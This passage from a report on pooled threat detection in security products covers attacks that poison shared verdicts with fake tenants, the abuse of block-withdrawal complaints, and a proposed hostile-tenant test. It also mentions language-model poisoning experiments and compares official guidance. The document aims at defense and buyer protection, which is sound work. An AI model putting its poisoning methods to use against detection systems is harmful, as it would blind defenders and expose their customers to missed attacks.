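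Attackers may also try to abuse the process for withdrawing blocks. Bursztein advises expecting attackers to exploit any feedback mechanism, and a complaint that a block is wrong is feedback. If a vendor lifts blocks as soon as someone complains, criminals have an easier way in than poisoning. The vendor could instead reduce the block to an alert while an analyst checks the complaint.

Bursztein also warns that whoever gains from false reports isn't necessarily behind them, because attackers sometimes boost innocent content to cover their tracks. Vendors should be equally careful about blaming the customer whose account sent the false verdicts, who may be the victim of a break-in or have an honest local exception like the bank's.

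### Attacking one's own pool

A vendor can measure most of these weaknesses by simulating an attack. It sets up fake tenants in a separate copy of its system, to protect real customers, and installs on them a harmless program that behaves like an attacker's tool. The fake tenants close every alert about the program as benign. The vendor then checks whether another test tenant still gets an alert about it.

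The test should vary the number of honest reports, because rare programs are the easiest to clear. Testing zero, five and 500 honest reports with one, three and ten fake tenants takes nine runs. Nine more can test the opposite attack, in which the fake tenants report a legitimate program as malicious. The vendor's staff shouldn't know about the test beforehand. The vendor should report how many fake tenants each attack needed and how long its staff took to notice.

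The vendor should also run a test in which a tenant truthfully reports that it has permission to use the remote-control program, then check whether the system treats the program as less suspicious for other tenants. A shared error is most likely to start this way, and a test that looks only for malicious behavior would miss it.

None of the vendors described so far appears to have published a test of this kind. Running one wouldn't cost much, since the vendor already owns the system and needs no outside data.

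### Leaving the pool

Opting out can mean no longer contributing to the pool, no longer receiving from it, or both, and a vendor should price and explain each choice separately. Terms vary widely. ExtraHop's cloud product makes sharing compulsory, while Darktrace and EmilyAI offer a choice.

Buyers should also ask what happens to their past data if they leave. Guided Response retrains from scratch, so a customer's verdicts disappear from its models within 180 days. A vendor that keeps updating one model has no such automatic limit, and may have to retrain from an older version to remove a customer's influence.

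The vendor would have to make the missing comparison between pooled and unpooled detection to say what a customer would lose without pooling. A single customer can't easily do this with a trial. If it faces four real attacks in a year, and the pooled product stops three while an isolated one would have stopped two, the difference could be due to chance. The vendor can combine results from hundreds of customers of similar size and industry, and should show buyers the combined results.

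### Notice, and who pays

Customers harmed by a missed attack may not know that a shared verdict was involved, so the vendor has to tell them. The contract should require the vendor to notify every customer that received the verdict, including those that haven't reported harm, within a set time of confirming the error, perhaps 72 hours.

Liability is harder to obtain, because software contracts often limit what a vendor owes to about a year's fees. A customer that pays $10,000 a year would then recover less than 3% of the $355,000 that ransomware victims paid on average in Coalition's 2025 claims. Vendors have reason to set this limit, since a shared error can hurt many customers at once. If a vendor has 10,000 customers at $10,000 each, and one wrong verdict costs a tenth of them $355,000 apiece, the losses come to $355 million, more than three times its yearly revenue. The vendor could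 not pay that whatever its contracts said, so buyers gain more by insisting on prompt notice and on help with the investigation at the vendor's expense.

Customers who contribute verdicts also need protection. The bank gave an honest verdict when it cleared its testers' program, and the vendor chose to apply that verdict to other customers. A contract that held customers responsible for how their honest verdicts affect others would discourage them from grading alerts.

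### What official guidance requires

No official document covers all eight demands, and few such documents bind vendors. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain, only makes recommendations. It is strongest on the origin of data. The agencies recommend keeping a signed record that allows new entries but no changes to old ones, so that nobody can alter the data unnoticed. They also recommend that developers verify a model again whenever it incorporates user feedback, which for Guided Response would mean every week.

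Some of their other advice fits pooled detection less well. They suggest asking providers to certify that their systems contain no data known to be compromised. A certificate for a model that retrains weekly is out of date within days, and it would not cover the bank's verdict, because nobody would know that verdict was a problem. They say that more clean data helps if the poisoned examples are few, but in the language-model experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work regardless of the amount of clean text. They also suggest that abrupt changes in a model point to an attacker and gradual ones to ordinary drift, although a patient attacker can make gradual changes too.

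ETSI, a European standards body, goes further in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards organizations had until September 30, 2026 to adopt the standard, and companies follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. To comply, a company must ("shall") tell users where and how their data will be used, including for retraining. It is only advised ("should") to hire independent testers and to make sure that users don't gain unintended influence over the system, which is the provision closest to the hostile-tenant test.

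ETSI assigns duties by role. A customer of a pooled service might be an end user or, if it builds the product into its own infrastructure, a system operator. System operators have to test the system before deployment and check their suppliers. A buyer should ask the vendor to state in the contract which role each party has.

NIST, the US standards institute, has a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which ETSI cites in its principle on assessing threats. The taxonomy gives buyers and vendors shared names for attacks but doesn't oblige anyone to prevent them. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is closer to a buyer's needs because it covers companies that buy AI as well as those that build it, and NIST suggests using it to communicate expectations to outside parties. Pooled detection falls under two of the profile's three headings because it is both a defense that uses AI and an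 AI system that needs defending. But the profile is still a preliminary draft. The project's page, now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* because the Trump administration refers to AI as "super intelligence," lists it as under review now that public comments have closed.

NIST may eventually help with the last demand too. In November 2026, MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported that NIST plans to revise its advice on responding to incidents and to examine what logs and evidence AI incidents require. Participants in the workshop behind the plans had asked for clear responsibilities across vendors.

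Microsoft sets the rules with the most force over security vendors. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) lists conditions for members of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, a program for makers of Windows antivirus software. Members must now release security updates gradually, in rings, monitor the results, and test their incident response procedures. CrowdStrike says it meets all the new standards. These conditions cover updates to Windows computers, so they could leave out much of pooled detection. A reputation score or triage model that changes in the vendor's data center may never reach the customer as an update.

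| Demand | NSA and partners | ETSI | Microsoft's rules for partners | Vendors with a partial public answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data flows | Recommend tracking data inside the system | Required | Not covered | EmilyAI, ExtraHop, Microsoft |
| Limits on influence | Recommend removing suspicious data | Requires controls on outside access, such as rate limits | Not covered | EmilyAI |
| Confirmation | Recommend agreement among sources, for web data only | Not covered | Not covered | EmilyAI, eSentire |
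| Staged release | Not covered | Requires notice of model updates, recommends previews | Required for updates to Windows computers | Microsoft, WatchGuard |
| Origin and withdrawal | Recommend a signed record | Requires an audit trail, recommends being able to restore a good state | Requires tested incident response | EmilyAI |
| Hostile-tenant test | Recommend verification after user feedback | Requires security tests, recommends a check for unintended influence | Not covered | None known |
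| Opting out | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | EmilyAI, ExtraHop, Darktrace |
| Notice and liability | Not covered | Recommends agreeing incident support in contracts | Requires tested incident response | None known |

Of the organizations in the table, only Microsoft can require staged release in exchange for something vendors want, and staged release is the demand vendors have answered most fully. WatchGuard and the smaller vendors ThreatDown and Total Defense publish how they stage their releases. An outage that crashed millions of computers prompted Microsoft's rules. Wrong shared verdicts have caused no comparable public failure, which may be why the rules don't cover them.

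### Mass attacks and targeted ones

A small firm that mainly faces mass phishing and common malware gains the most from the pool and faces the least risk from it, because many honest customers report the same attacks. It should accept shared alerts and blocks quickly and keep the default release settings. If it has nobody to read alerts, automatic blocking is more useful than an extra warning. It should press the vendor on how fast it removes a wrong block, since one that stops the firm's accounting software could halt the business, and on how soon it tells customers about a mistake. It should also ask for a way to enter its own exceptions by hand, since a pooled model may contain almost no information about so small a customer.

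An organization that attackers target specifically, such as a bank, a ministry or a defense contractor, should refuse shared suppressions altogether. An attacker can choose a tool few others have reported, and may be willing to poison the pool first. A missed attack also costs much more. If it costs $500,000 instead of $5,000, suppressing an alert to save $50 of an analyst's time is worthwhile only if the suppression is right more than 99.99% of the time. To have reasonable confidence in that, a buyer would have to check 30,000 suppressed alerts without finding an error, which would cost $1.5 million.

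A buyer should also insist on the hostile-tenant test for rare items. It may want to receive pooled findings without contributing its own, because an unusual attack can identify its victim. It still needs good local detection against malware built for it alone.

Many organizations face both kinds of attack. A hospital receives the same phishing emails as everyone else and may also be a target for spies. It could use everything the pool offers on its ordinary office computers but not apply shared suppressions to the servers that hold patient records. Vendors that already let customers put groups of devices in different release rings could also let them choose how each group uses shared verdicts.

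### Would disclosure help attackers?

Vendors can object that answering these questions would show criminals how to poison the pool. Bursztein gives this objection some support by advising defenders to reveal as little as possible to anyone probing a system, to delay feedback and to leave out details such as confidence values. An attacker can also be a customer, so whatever a vendor tells 10,000 customers is effectively public.

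Keeping a weak rule secret protects it only briefly. If three tenants are enough to lift a block, an attacker who doesn't know this can buy subscriptions one at a time until the block disappears, and pays no more than if the number were public. If lifting a block takes 1,001 of 10,000 tenants, knowing the rule doesn't make the attack any easier.

Some details should stay secret. An attacker who knew what was in the fixed test set could poison the model in ways that testing wouldn't catch. Exact weights, like those Microsoft withholds for TITAN, would help an attacker push a score just past a cutoff. If a vendor finds that a single fake tenant can clear a rare tool, it should fix that flaw before publishing the finding.

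A vendor can tell every customer which limits exist, how quickly it withdraws verdicts and what the contract says. It can show the numbers and test results to an independent assessor, who publishes a conclusion. EmilyAI's records are meant to allow such outside checks. A customer asking about a verdict needs to know the number and age of its sources, but not their identities.

### Buyers without bargaining power

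Most customers can't negotiate. A firm that pays $10,000 a year to a vendor with $100 million in revenue accounts for 0.01% of it and will get the standard contract. This probably rules out the liability demand for nearly everyone. But the firm can still use the vendor's answers, or its failure to answer, to choose between products and to decide which automatic actions to leave on.

Small customers can benefit from what a more powerful party obtains from vendors. WatchGuard wrote its account of staged release to show that it meets Microsoft's requirements, and any customer can now read it. But Microsoft requires members of its program to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and customers see only what each vendor decides to publish.

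Other parties could play a similar role. A managed service provider that buys for 100 such firms controls a $1 million contract. Cyber insurers, which pay for some of the missed attacks, could ask about shared suppressions before setting a premium. Customers without this kind of help can ask the vendor in a one-line email whether it complies with ETSI's standard, and the vendor doesn't have to rewrite its contract to answer.

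Vendors may also come to want a good answer for their own legal protection. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, suggests that NIST's profile could become a benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs even though it isn't binding. If it did, a vendor sued by a customer over a missed attack would have to explain why it hadn't followed the profile.
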